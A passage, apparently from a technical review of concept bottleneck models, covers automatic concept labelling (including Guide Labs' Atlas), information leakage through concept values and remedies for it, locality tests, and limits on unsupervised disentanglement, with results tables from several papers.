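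$$W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c)\, h$$

Suppose $h$ has two entries, the value of "yeoxs" is $h_1 + h_2$, and the value of "mdacdbud" is $h_1 - h_2$. If the best score for "hawk" is $3h_1 + h_2$, the predictor can compute it by giving the two concepts weights of 2 and 1. This is the mixed layer from the first section with nonsense names. The same method works for any list that has at least as many sufficiently different concepts as $h$ has entries. A shorter list loses some of the information but may keep enough for the task.

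In such a model the names make no difference to the accuracy, so high accuracy is no evidence that the names are right.

Tapli and colleagues respond by adding a layer that replaces negative values with zero, which makes the encoder non-linear, and training the encoder to match the scores from an image-text model. On ImageNet100, using random strings instead of sensible concepts then reduced accuracy by about 25 points, from about 85 per cent to roughly 60 per cent. This is an improvement, but accuracy with random strings is still far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing.

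A non-linear encoder doesn't remove the underlying problem either. The image-text model's scores are weighted sums of the entries in its image vector, so if an encoder reproduced the scores perfectly, a linear predictor could recover the vector from them. Random strings may do worse here mainly because the encoder has trouble reproducing their scores. Limiting how many concepts the predictor can use for each class probably helps more, since recovering the vector tends to require many concepts at once.

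Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to test the concept list without any training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them into shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate. On ImageNet100, the concepts from GPT-3 had an entropy of 3.66, the same as an even spread over 39 concepts. The Roman law terms were equivalent to 90 concepts and the random strings to 96. The test was much less decisive for birds, perhaps because the image-text model recognises such fine details poorly. The attributes people had chosen were equivalent to 74 concepts and the Roman law terms to 89. The test evaluates a whole list, so it can't show whether "hooked bill" has the right value for a particular bird.

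### Checking the values against people

Checking the automatic concept values requires comparing them with labels from people. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier study that did this for a bottleneck built on CLIP's scores. The study found that the classifier relied on irrelevant concepts and that its agreement with the true concepts was very low, in some cases close to zero.

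Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, examined LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. They gave all three methods the human-written concept list for each dataset, so a badly chosen list could not explain poor results. The automatic labels often differed considerably from the human ones, and models with good task accuracy did not reliably have good concepts.

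The follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having*, tests the same three methods and a fully hand-labelled bottleneck on four image collections. The table shows results for three of them, which contain computer-generated shapes, celebrity faces and birds. The task columns give the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect model. The concept columns give the chance that an image with a concept gets a higher value for that concept than an image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

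| Concept labels | Shapes, task | Shapes, concepts | Faces, task | Faces, concepts | Birds, task | Birds, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 340 images by hand | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

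On birds, Label-free CBM identifies species almost as well as the hand-labelled model, although its concept values are slightly worse than guesses. On faces, where the task is to tell men from women, all three automatic methods beat the hand-labelled model even though their concepts are much poorer. Errors in the human labels can explain some of the disagreement on birds, but not on the shapes, where a program set each image's exact colours and forms. VLG-CBM's labels are much better than the others on birds, but no better on shapes or faces. On photographs of skin lesions, it ranks the concepts no better than chance, and the other two methods do only slightly better.

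The last row is a compromise that Debole and colleagues call VH-CBM. People label 340 images, and a Gaussian process (a statistical method that predicts from nearby examples and estimates its own uncertainty) extends the labels to the rest. The Gaussian process uses image vectors from an existing network, here DINO, and its uncertainty helps show which concepts people should label next. On birds, VH-CBM reached 0.94 for concepts, while an ordinary bottleneck with the same number of labelled images reached 0.84.

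Much of the improvement probably comes from DINO's image vectors. A linear probe on the same vectors, trained with equally few labels, did about as well as VH-CBM on faces and skin lesions. DINO is also the stronger image network, which may explain why VH-CBM is so much better than the fully hand-labelled model at naming bird species. Still, a few hundred labels from people gave better concepts than any of the three fully automatic methods on all four collections.

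### Atlas: concepts for a trillion words

Describing text takes many more concepts than describing birds, and language models train on far more text than people could label. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, therefore developed an automatic labelling system called Atlas and used its labels to train a model, Steerling-8B. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain that existing concept lists were unsuitable. For example, one consisted of 40,000 frequent words, and single words can't express ideas that take several sentences to develop.

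Atlas starts with 6.6 million documents from the web, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. A program splits them into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens (words or parts of words), or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model then writes 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, covering its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. For a passage in which Pokémon characters go fishing, the tags include "adventure", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques". The designers chose Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion weights, mainly because its output followed the required format, and even a 1 per cent failure rate would have spoiled almost half a million chunks.

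The first stage produces about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The second stage turns each tag into a vector and sorts the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together. The language model rates how well the tags in each cluster belong together, and about 17,000 clusters fail this check. The model then writes a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster and merges near-duplicates over several rounds. The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,606 come from the clusters, and the rest come from fixed lists for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI safety.

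Running a large language model over the whole training text would have been slow, so the third stage trains a smaller annotator on 2.3 million chunks. The annotator turns each chunk into a vector and compares it with a vector for each concept. Its training data only mark concepts as present, and a missing tag may only mean that the language model omitted the concept. The loss therefore treats missing labels as unknown rather than negative, and separately penalizes confident guesses about them. Guide Labs then ran the annotator over about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

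A language model rated samples from each stage on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the label is at least minimally present in the chunk. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the annotator's labels on new text 2.94. The annotator's labels averaged at least 2 in 95.5 per cent of chunks, but a chunk can reach that average with two labels rated 1 if a third is rated 4. These ratings cover only the labels the annotator assigned, so they don't measure how many concepts it missed.

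### What the blind study tested

Madsen and colleagues were also concerned that a language model might give a convincing name to a cluster that makes no sense to people. To test this, they listed the words that are most typical of each concept's chunks, according to

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word that is 100 times as frequent in those chunks as in the whole collection has a lift of 100. Nine people saw such word lists for 100 concepts and tried to name the idea behind each. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and judged the list incoherent or noisy in 17 per cent.

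In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists, without knowing where the names came from. Some of the names were distractors, taken either from a concept with a similar name vector or from a neighbouring concept in a library classification.

| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| From Atlas | 3.98 |
| Written by people in the first part | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar name vector | 2.72 |
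| Neighbour in the library classification | 2.08 |

The names from Atlas did well even though raters judged them against the word lists, which the human authors had seen and the language model had not. The language model had worked from the original tags, which may well be the better source for a name. The comparison covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand, so it provides little evidence about rare or highly technical ones.

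Even if a label has a good name, the annotator may apply it to the wrong text. Suppose that half of the chunks labeled "gradient clipping" are unrelated to it. The word "gradient" might then have a lift of about 50 instead of 100, which would still put it near the top of the list, so people would choose the same name. To detect such errors, people have to read the chunks together with their labels. Madsen and colleagues had people do this for the tags and the derived concepts, with 50 chunks each, but for the annotator's labels they report only the language model's ratings.

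## Leakage: extra information in the concept values

Even when every label is right, a concept value can carry more than its name suggests. Take a model with a single concept, "has wings", and two classes of animal, A and B, which both have wings. The true value of the concept is no help in telling the classes apart. But joint training, in which the task loss also shapes the encoder, can produce an encoder that outputs 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B. The predictor then computes

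$$s = 100 \times \text{has wings} - 90$$

and answers "A" when the score is positive. Class A gets 5 and class B gets −5, so the model is always right, with a probability of about 99 per cent. Someone who inspects the concept values sees that the model found wings on both animals, which is true.

Now a user corrects the value for an animal of class B from 0.85 to its true label, 1. The score rises to 10, and the answer changes from "B", which was right, to "A". An animal of class A also scores 10 after the same correction, so the model can no longer separate the two classes.

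Leakage is information in the concept values that the predictor uses but that the concept's name doesn't describe. If two equally common classes both have wings, for example, the network can distinguish them by setting "has wings" to 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal this, because both values round to the correct label. The leakage also adds little to the concept loss. If that loss is the squared difference from the label, it averages 0.0125, while separating the classes lowers the average task loss (the negative logarithm of the right class's probability) from 0.69 to 0.01. A larger weight on the concept loss shrinks the gap between the two values but doesn't remove the leakage. With values of 1 and 0.99, a predictor that computes $1000 \times \text{has wings} - 995$ still gives 5 and −5, and the concept loss is only 0.00005.

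When a model uses several concepts, the differences between their values can carry extra information. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an encoder that rates "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, but a predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two values.

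### Concepts that should not have helped

Margeloiu and colleagues had noticed the problem in jointly trained models and suggested training the encoder without the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested this suggestion on handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the right value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A predictor given the true concept labels could only guess, and would be right half the time. With sequential training, the predictor was right 69 per cent of the time.

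The extra information came from the encoder's output, which depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two images that both get a "no" can lie at different distances. In this experiment, the values for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' positions along the direction in which they varied most. That position alone is enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. No task gradient had reached the encoder, so the distances were a by-product of learning the concepts, and the predictor used them. Sequential training therefore removes the leakage caused by the task gradient but not the leakage caused by these distances.

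In a second experiment, each example had two input numbers and belonged to one of three concepts, and the task's boundary cut across the concepts. A predictor trained on the true concept labels reached 74.5 per cent accuracy. The encoder identified the right concept for 87.0 per cent of examples, yet a predictor trained on its imperfect values reached 95.9 per cent, close to the 99.3 per cent of a network without concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the concept values and found the original data in them, only slightly distorted. When they used a sigmoid function to keep the values between 0 and 1, which distorts the data more, accuracy dropped to 89.5 per cent. The concepts were the same in both versions, so accuracy is a poor guide to how relevant a model's concepts are.

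Another experiment used concepts with no meaning. Each concept was defined by a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values, with images on one side labelled "yes" and the rest "no". The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| Random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Encoder's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
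| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99 per cent. The difference between the columns is leakage, which grows from 3 to 14 points. The middle column shows a separate problem. A hundred random yes-or-no divisions of the data locate an image fairly well, so even the answers to meaningless questions can support a decent classifier. Rounding the values would not help with that, because they contain only the answers.

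### A spare unit and uncorrelated axes

If the concept list is incomplete, one might add an unlabelled unit to the model and hope that it captures whatever is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on artificial data with three independent quantities. The concepts were whether each quantity was positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two of them were. The signs of two quantities settle the answer only when they agree, which is half the time, so a predictor that knows only these two signs can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. A jointly trained bottleneck with two units, labelled with those two signs, was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

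To find out whether the two labelled units carried information about the third sign, they measured how well each unit ranked the examples by that sign, on the same scale as the purity measure for concept whitening, where 0.5 is chance. The units scored 0.75 and 0.74 in the model with only two units, and 0.68 and 0.69 when an unlabelled third unit was added. In a model with labels for all three signs, the same two units still scored 0.64 and 0.66, so the concepts were partly mixed even with a full set of labels. Adding the unlabelled unit therefore closed over half of the gap between the two-unit model and the fully labelled one.

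Mahinpei and colleagues stress that the spare unit itself did not reliably pick up the missing sign, scoring 0.4 ± 0.4. This score is hard to interpret because nothing fixes the direction of an unlabelled unit, and a score near 0 means that the unit tracks the sign perfectly but in reverse. The wide spread suggests that many runs were close to one extreme or the other. In some runs the unit also carried information about the two labelled concepts, and without a label a user could not tell what it represented in a given run.

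Concept whitening, which removes correlations between the axes of a layer, did not prevent leakage either. In a network trained to decide whether a digit is below 4, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each of three concepts from any of the axes, including axes aligned with a different concept. Uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if one value is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is zero, but the first determines the second. The purity measure also covers less than the network uses, because it reduces each axis's map of activations to a single number while the later layers receive the whole map.

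### Passing on only yes or no

Rounding would have removed the leak in the wings example, because 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1. A *hard* bottleneck gives the predictor only zeros and ones. Havasi and colleagues train the predictor on true labels rather than the encoder's values, so it cannot learn to use information hidden in those values. When the model is in use, they draw 200 random sets of yes-or-no values according to the encoder's probabilities and average the predictor's answers.

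Hard bottlenecks tend to be less accurate, and Havasi and colleagues give two reasons. The concepts may not contain enough information for the task, which leaves a gap that other models fill by leaking. The second reason is that the encoder usually predicts each concept separately. Suppose it cannot tell whether an animal has fur or scales and gives each a probability of 0.5. Separate draws then produce an animal with both a quarter of the time and an animal with neither another quarter of the time. Their remedy is to predict the concepts one after another, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones:

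$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

If the first draw gives fur, the probability of scales drops to 0, and if it gives no fur, that probability rises to 1. This leaves only the two sensible combinations, fur without scales and scales without fur.

A correction then also affects the other concepts. If a user marks scales as present, the model weights each draw by the probability it had assigned to scales in that draw. Draws with fur get weight 0 and draws without fur get weight 1, so the model drops fur even though fur comes before scales in the order.

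Havasi and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs and on hospital records. In the hospital task, a model uses a patient's measurements to predict a warning score from 0 to 15, with 22 concepts such as "severe fever". A concept prediction counts as correct here only if every concept is right, which is much stricter than the usual average over concepts.

| Model | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, score | Birds, all concepts | Birds, species |
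|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, probabilities | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Sequential, probabilities | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 1$ | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, one after another | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

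The joint bird model with the smallest $\lambda$ named the species correctly in 82 per cent of photographs, but it got every concept right in one photograph in a thousand. The sequential and joint models quickly got worse when a program replaced their predicted concepts with true ones, and they still made mistakes when all the concepts were true. The hard models and the independent model improved with the same replacements, and the hard model that predicts concepts one after another did best on both tasks.

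Some of the bird results make the hard models look better than they are. The encoders of the independent model and the plain hard model both learn only from concept labels, so hardness cannot explain why the independent model gets all concepts right for 48 per cent of photographs and the plain hard model for 68 per cent. The difference may come from training time, because the hard model went through the data 150 times and the others 60 times. The hard models also had a two-layer predictor, while the others had a linear one. And since all photographs of a species share the same labels, a model that predicts attributes in sequence can infer the species from the early ones and fill in the rest. This would explain why its two bird scores, 81.4 and 81.7 per cent, are nearly identical. On the hospital records, where this shortcut doesn't exist, the gain in concept accuracy was 2.3 points.

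*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows the effect of rounding more clearly. On artificial data whose concepts have no bearing on the answer, a bottleneck that passed on probabilities was highly accurate. Rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50 per cent, the level expected when the concepts are irrelevant. But rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concepts. The paper recovers some of this information by running the encoder repeatedly with random units switched off and using the variation between runs. This raised accuracy on two datasets designed so that uncertainty about the concepts matters.

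Concept values can still leak information after rounding. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points to irrelevant concepts as one source. Encoder errors may be another. If an encoder misses wings more often in class B than in class A, a predictor trained on its output can use the absence of a detected wing as evidence for B.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Comparing accuracy with and without rounding gives only a rough idea of how much leaks. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts $\hat c$ add about the answer $y$ for someone who already knows the true concepts $c$:

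$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

$H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer. In the wings example, with both classes equally common, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Seeing the concept value, 0.95 or 0.85, removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

These entropies are unknown for real models, so the method estimates them with two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other from the true and predicted concepts together. Each entropy is estimated by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the right answer, and the difference between the two estimates is the leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) already used the same formula.

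Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. They built concept labels from some of the input features, then mixed other features into the "predicted" concepts and into the answer. As they reduced the share of leaked features, the estimate fell in nearly all settings. The true quantity can't be negative, but a few estimates were, which can happen because each classifier makes its own errors. The estimate depended noticeably on the type of classifier, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable.

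Parisini and colleagues, whose work *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* cites, also described leakage in terms of information in 2025. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published scores that look at concepts individually or in pairs. Leaving out any scaling, they are

$$\text{CTL} = \operatorname*{mean}_{j}\big[I(\hat c_j; y) - I(c_j; y)\big], \qquad \text{ICL} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\big[I(\hat c_i; \hat c_j) - I(c_i; c_j)\big]$$

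Concept-task leakage (CTL) measures how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts, and it is high when one predicted value says more about another than the true labels would. ICL covers cases such as the spare-unit experiment, in which the predicted values of independent concepts depended on one another.

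Scores for single concepts can miss information encoded across several. Suppose blurry photographs lower the values for "fur" and "tail" together, by much more than those values differ between cats and dogs. Each value alone barely helps to identify the animal, so CTL stays close to zero, even though the difference between the two values identifies it. The measure by Makonnen and colleagues would detect this leakage because its classifier receives all the values at once.

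A model can also score low for the undesirable reason that it doesn't predict the answer from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters*, which used one training run per model, reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and only 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model predicts the answer from the image, so it did not need extra information in its concepts.

### Removing what the label does not cover

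*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces leakage to the training loss. The usual concept loss makes each value $z_j$ *sufficient* (it contains enough information to predict its concept) but doesn't require it to be *minimal* (to contain no other information). A value could even encode the entire photograph and still predict its concept perfectly.

The common cross-entropy loss doesn't fix the exact value of a concept. When the concept is present, the loss keeps falling as the logit rises, with no minimum at a particular value. Logits of 4 and 6 are therefore both acceptable, and the difference between them can encode other information. A squared difference from the label is stricter because it reaches zero only when every animal with wings gets exactly the same value. But even this doesn't prevent leakage when the predictor can amplify tiny differences, as in the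 example with 1 and 0.99.

The remedy adds a third term to the loss, and random noise. The paper calls the result a minimal concept bottleneck model. For a yes-or-no concept, the target $t(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(f_j(x), 1)\,\|\,\mathcal N(t(c_j), 1)\big)$$

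Here $f_j(x)$ is the encoder's output before the noise. The last term compares two bell curves of the same width and equals half the squared distance between their centres, $\tfrac12 (f_j(x) - t(c_j))^2$. On the logit scale, the wing values of 0.95 and 0.85 are 2.94 and 1.73, so the penalty is 0.002 for A and 0.80 for B, and it pulls B towards 3. The noise obscures the remaining gap. If the two classes are 0.1 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best possible guess of the class from one noisy value is right only 52 per cent of the time. A large weight in the predictor no longer helps, because it amplifies the noise as well as the gap.

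To test this, the paper leaves some known properties out of the concept list and measures how much of the uncertainty about them the concept layer removes, beyond what the true concepts remove. In MPI3D, a collection of images that vary in a few known factors, the task is to name an object's shape. For birds, the model receives 12 of the 27 attribute groups.

| Model | MPI3D, extra information | MPI3D, task | Birds, extra information | Birds, task | Birds, concepts |
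|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% | – |
| Usual bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 96.3% |
| Hard, one after another | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% | 96.2% |
| Penalty, weak | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% | 96.3% |
| Penalty, medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% | 96.1% |
| Penalty, strong | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% | 95.8% |

On MPI3D, the strong penalty removed all the extra information and cut accuracy by about three quarters. The chosen concepts hardly determine the shape, so nearly all of the usual bottleneck's correct predictions there had depended on leakage. The hard model had the same low accuracy, although its concept layer contained a lot of extra information. The paper measures that layer before its values are converted to yes or no, and the conversion kept the extra information from reaching the predictor.

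The usual bottleneck also kept information that was useless for the task. It removed 7.4 per cent of the uncertainty about a position unrelated to the shape, and even the weak penalty reduced that figure to zero.

The method was much less effective on photographs. For the bird images, the extra information fell from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent, but this drop is uncertain because the figures varied by about one point between runs. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the strong penalty reduced the extra information only from 18.5 to 17.6 per cent and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. According to the paper, complete removal is difficult when the images vary a lot.

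### Accuracy lost and corrections gained

The bird photographs are the only dataset for which both Havasi and colleagues and *There Was Never a Bottleneck* report accuracy and corrections. Each change below is relative to a leaky model from the same paper, which is the joint model with $\lambda = 0.1$ for the first four rows and the usual bottleneck for the last three.

| Remedy | Species accuracy, in points | When a program corrects concepts |
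|---|---|---|
| Joint training with $\lambda = 1$ | −7.3 | gets worse |
| Predictor trained on true labels | −9.9 | improves |
| Hard concepts | −3.2 | improves |
| Hard, one after another | −1.0 | improves most |
| Hard, one after another (second paper) | −2.1 | improves |
| Medium penalty with noise | −0.2 | improves more than the hard models |
| Strong penalty with noise | −4.1 | gains most when many concepts change |

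A heavier concept loss is the simplest remedy but seems to be the worst, since it lowers accuracy and corrections still do harm. The choice between the other methods is less clear, because each responded best to corrections in the paper that proposed it. Predicting bird attributes one after another took roughly five times as much total computing time as training an ordinary bottleneck. The penalty takes little computing time but requires choosing $\gamma$, and when the concepts are incomplete, a small change in $\gamma$ can determine whether the model works at all. On MPI3D, going from a weak to a medium penalty halved accuracy.

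For animal photographs, where the concept values carried little extra information to begin with, the same paper found almost no difference between methods under correction. It would make sense to measure leakage before putting effort into removing it.

None of these remedies can supply information that the concepts lack. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) rejects the view that all leakage must go, and it notes that restricting the predictor to the concept values can substantially reduce accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues see a use for leakage as a diagnostic: if probabilities predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values do, the concept list may need new entries, or an expert may need to split a concept into finer ones. Havasi and colleagues turn the question of missing concepts into a completeness score,

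$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

which is 1 when the input adds nothing to the true concepts and 0 when the concepts are irrelevant, as in the wings example. They estimate it with a model that has an extra unlabelled channel. For birds, the score reached 1 before they had added all the groups of attributes, yet further groups still made it easier to name the species from the true labels. A bird's belly may be out of sight in the photograph, and then a label for its colour tells the predictor something that no encoder could have found in the image.

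## Whether a unit means what its label says

A leaky concept value still follows its concept but also carries extra information. A unit can also follow the wrong thing, as when one labelled "hooked bill" responds to grass. Measuring concept accuracy often doesn't reveal this, because things that occur together with a concept can predict it well.

### Two concepts that agree on 95 per cent of photographs

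Suppose that in a collection of 1,000 bird photographs, 475 show both a hooked bill and grass, 475 show neither, 25 show only a hooked bill and 25 show only grass. A unit that detects only grass matches the "hooked bill" label in 95 per cent of the photographs. Its average squared difference from the label is 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a unit that always outputs 0.5, so it achieves four fifths of the possible reduction in concept loss.

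The last fifth would favour the bill if bills were as easy to detect as grass. But a bill covers few pixels, and a unit that looks at the bill and misjudges it in 5 per cent of photographs has the same loss as the grass unit. Training can also end up with a mixture, such as

$$\text{value} = 0.6 \times \text{hooked bill} + 0.4 \times \text{grass}$$

This value is on the correct side of 0.5 in every photograph, so its accuracy is 100 per cent, and its loss is only 0.008. But removing the grass from behind a hooked-billed bird lowers the value from 1 to 0.6.

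Labelling errors make the two concepts even harder to tell apart. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect bill detector matches 90 per cent of them and a perfect grass detector matches 86 per cent. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) mentions both problems and gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background.

With many concepts, a unit can do well without looking for its own concept at all. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound for this. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values are clues to another concept. Each clue is right with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ and occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the images. A predictor that uses only these clues can then keep its error to

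$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The last term is the chance that no clue occurs, if the clues are independent. With ten clues that each occur in half the images and are right 95 per cent of the time, the bound is 5.1 per cent.

### Where concept predictors look

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps to estimate how much each pixel affects a concept's predicted value. The paper's main method adds up the gradient as an image of random noise gradually turns into the photograph. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods tested highlighted the leg.

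The maps looked much the same for an encoder trained only on concept labels, so the task gradient can't be the whole explanation. The species-wide labels are a likely cause, because anything that helps identify the species also helps predict its wing pattern. Sinha and Zhang add that nothing in the training ties a concept to a particular place in the image.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that a model could predict the length of a bird's bill without seeing the bill. Concepts with similar predicted values often had similar saliency maps. But such maps are weak evidence by themselves, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

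Probes on finished networks have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary concept probes with probes deliberately trained on features that accompany the concept but are not part of it. It reports that ordinary probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

### Changing an unrelated part of the image

A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the concept value changes. Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines the concept. A model respects *locality* if changes outside this region do not affect the concept's value.

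The masking test covers either the concept's own region of an image or an unrelated concept's region, and measures the average change in the concept's value on a scale from 0 to 1. The test used artificial images of triangles and squares, the bird photographs, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Images | Model | Own region covered | Other region covered |
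|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On birds, the choice of which part to cover made almost no difference. A model could still give the tail's colour when the tail was hidden, apparently by inferring it from the head and body. Training rewards this inference because all birds of a species share the same labels. The ordinary bottleneck did somewhat better on the everyday scenes, where each image has its own labels.

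The shapes are a useful comparison because the shape in one position is independent of the shape in another. The ordinary bottleneck passed the masking test on them but failed a harsher test, in which a program searches for the change outside the region that moves the value most. In networks with seven layers, the value could move across the whole scale. Even in the shallowest networks, the average change was at least 0.4, although every network had perfect concept accuracy. The patterns the search finds may not resemble real images, so they show what a unit can respond to, which may differ from what usually drives it.

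Concept embedding models reduced this worst-case change on shapes to 0.72, which Raman and colleagues find promising. The masking results suggest otherwise, since covering the wrong shape changed the value in these models almost as much as covering the right one.

More varied training data helped more clearly. In a third test, Raman and colleagues measured the largest difference in a concept's predicted value between images with the same true value. This difference shrank as the training data included more combinations of concepts, falling to 0.06 for shapes and 0.14 for birds and everyday scenes with half of the available combinations. The difference also includes ordinary mistakes, though, because the test doesn't keep the concept's own region of the image unchanged.

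### What unlabelled data cannot settle

If labels are this unreliable a guide, one might hope to find the separate features in the data alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem concerns data generated from two or more independent quantities $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, with density

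$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$$

It says that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

In other words, changing any one of the original quantities changes all of the new ones.

The proof constructs such a function. Suppose each image shows a disc whose size and brightness are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The function first stretches each quantity so that it follows a standard bell curve. It then rotates the pair, which mixes the two quantities but leaves their joint distribution unchanged, because that distribution is the same in every direction. Finally, it undoes the stretching.

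| Size, brightness | After stretching | After a 45-degree rotation | New quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

The two discs differ only in brightness, yet both new quantities change. Like size and brightness, the new quantities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they describe exactly the same images. A method given only the images therefore can't determine which pair is intended. Units that match one pair mix the two quantities in the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help.

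The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions. A sparsity penalty, for instance, works if the intended features are sparse in the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six methods that need no labels. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and without labels they found no reliable way to pick out the good models.

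### Alignment in GlanceNets

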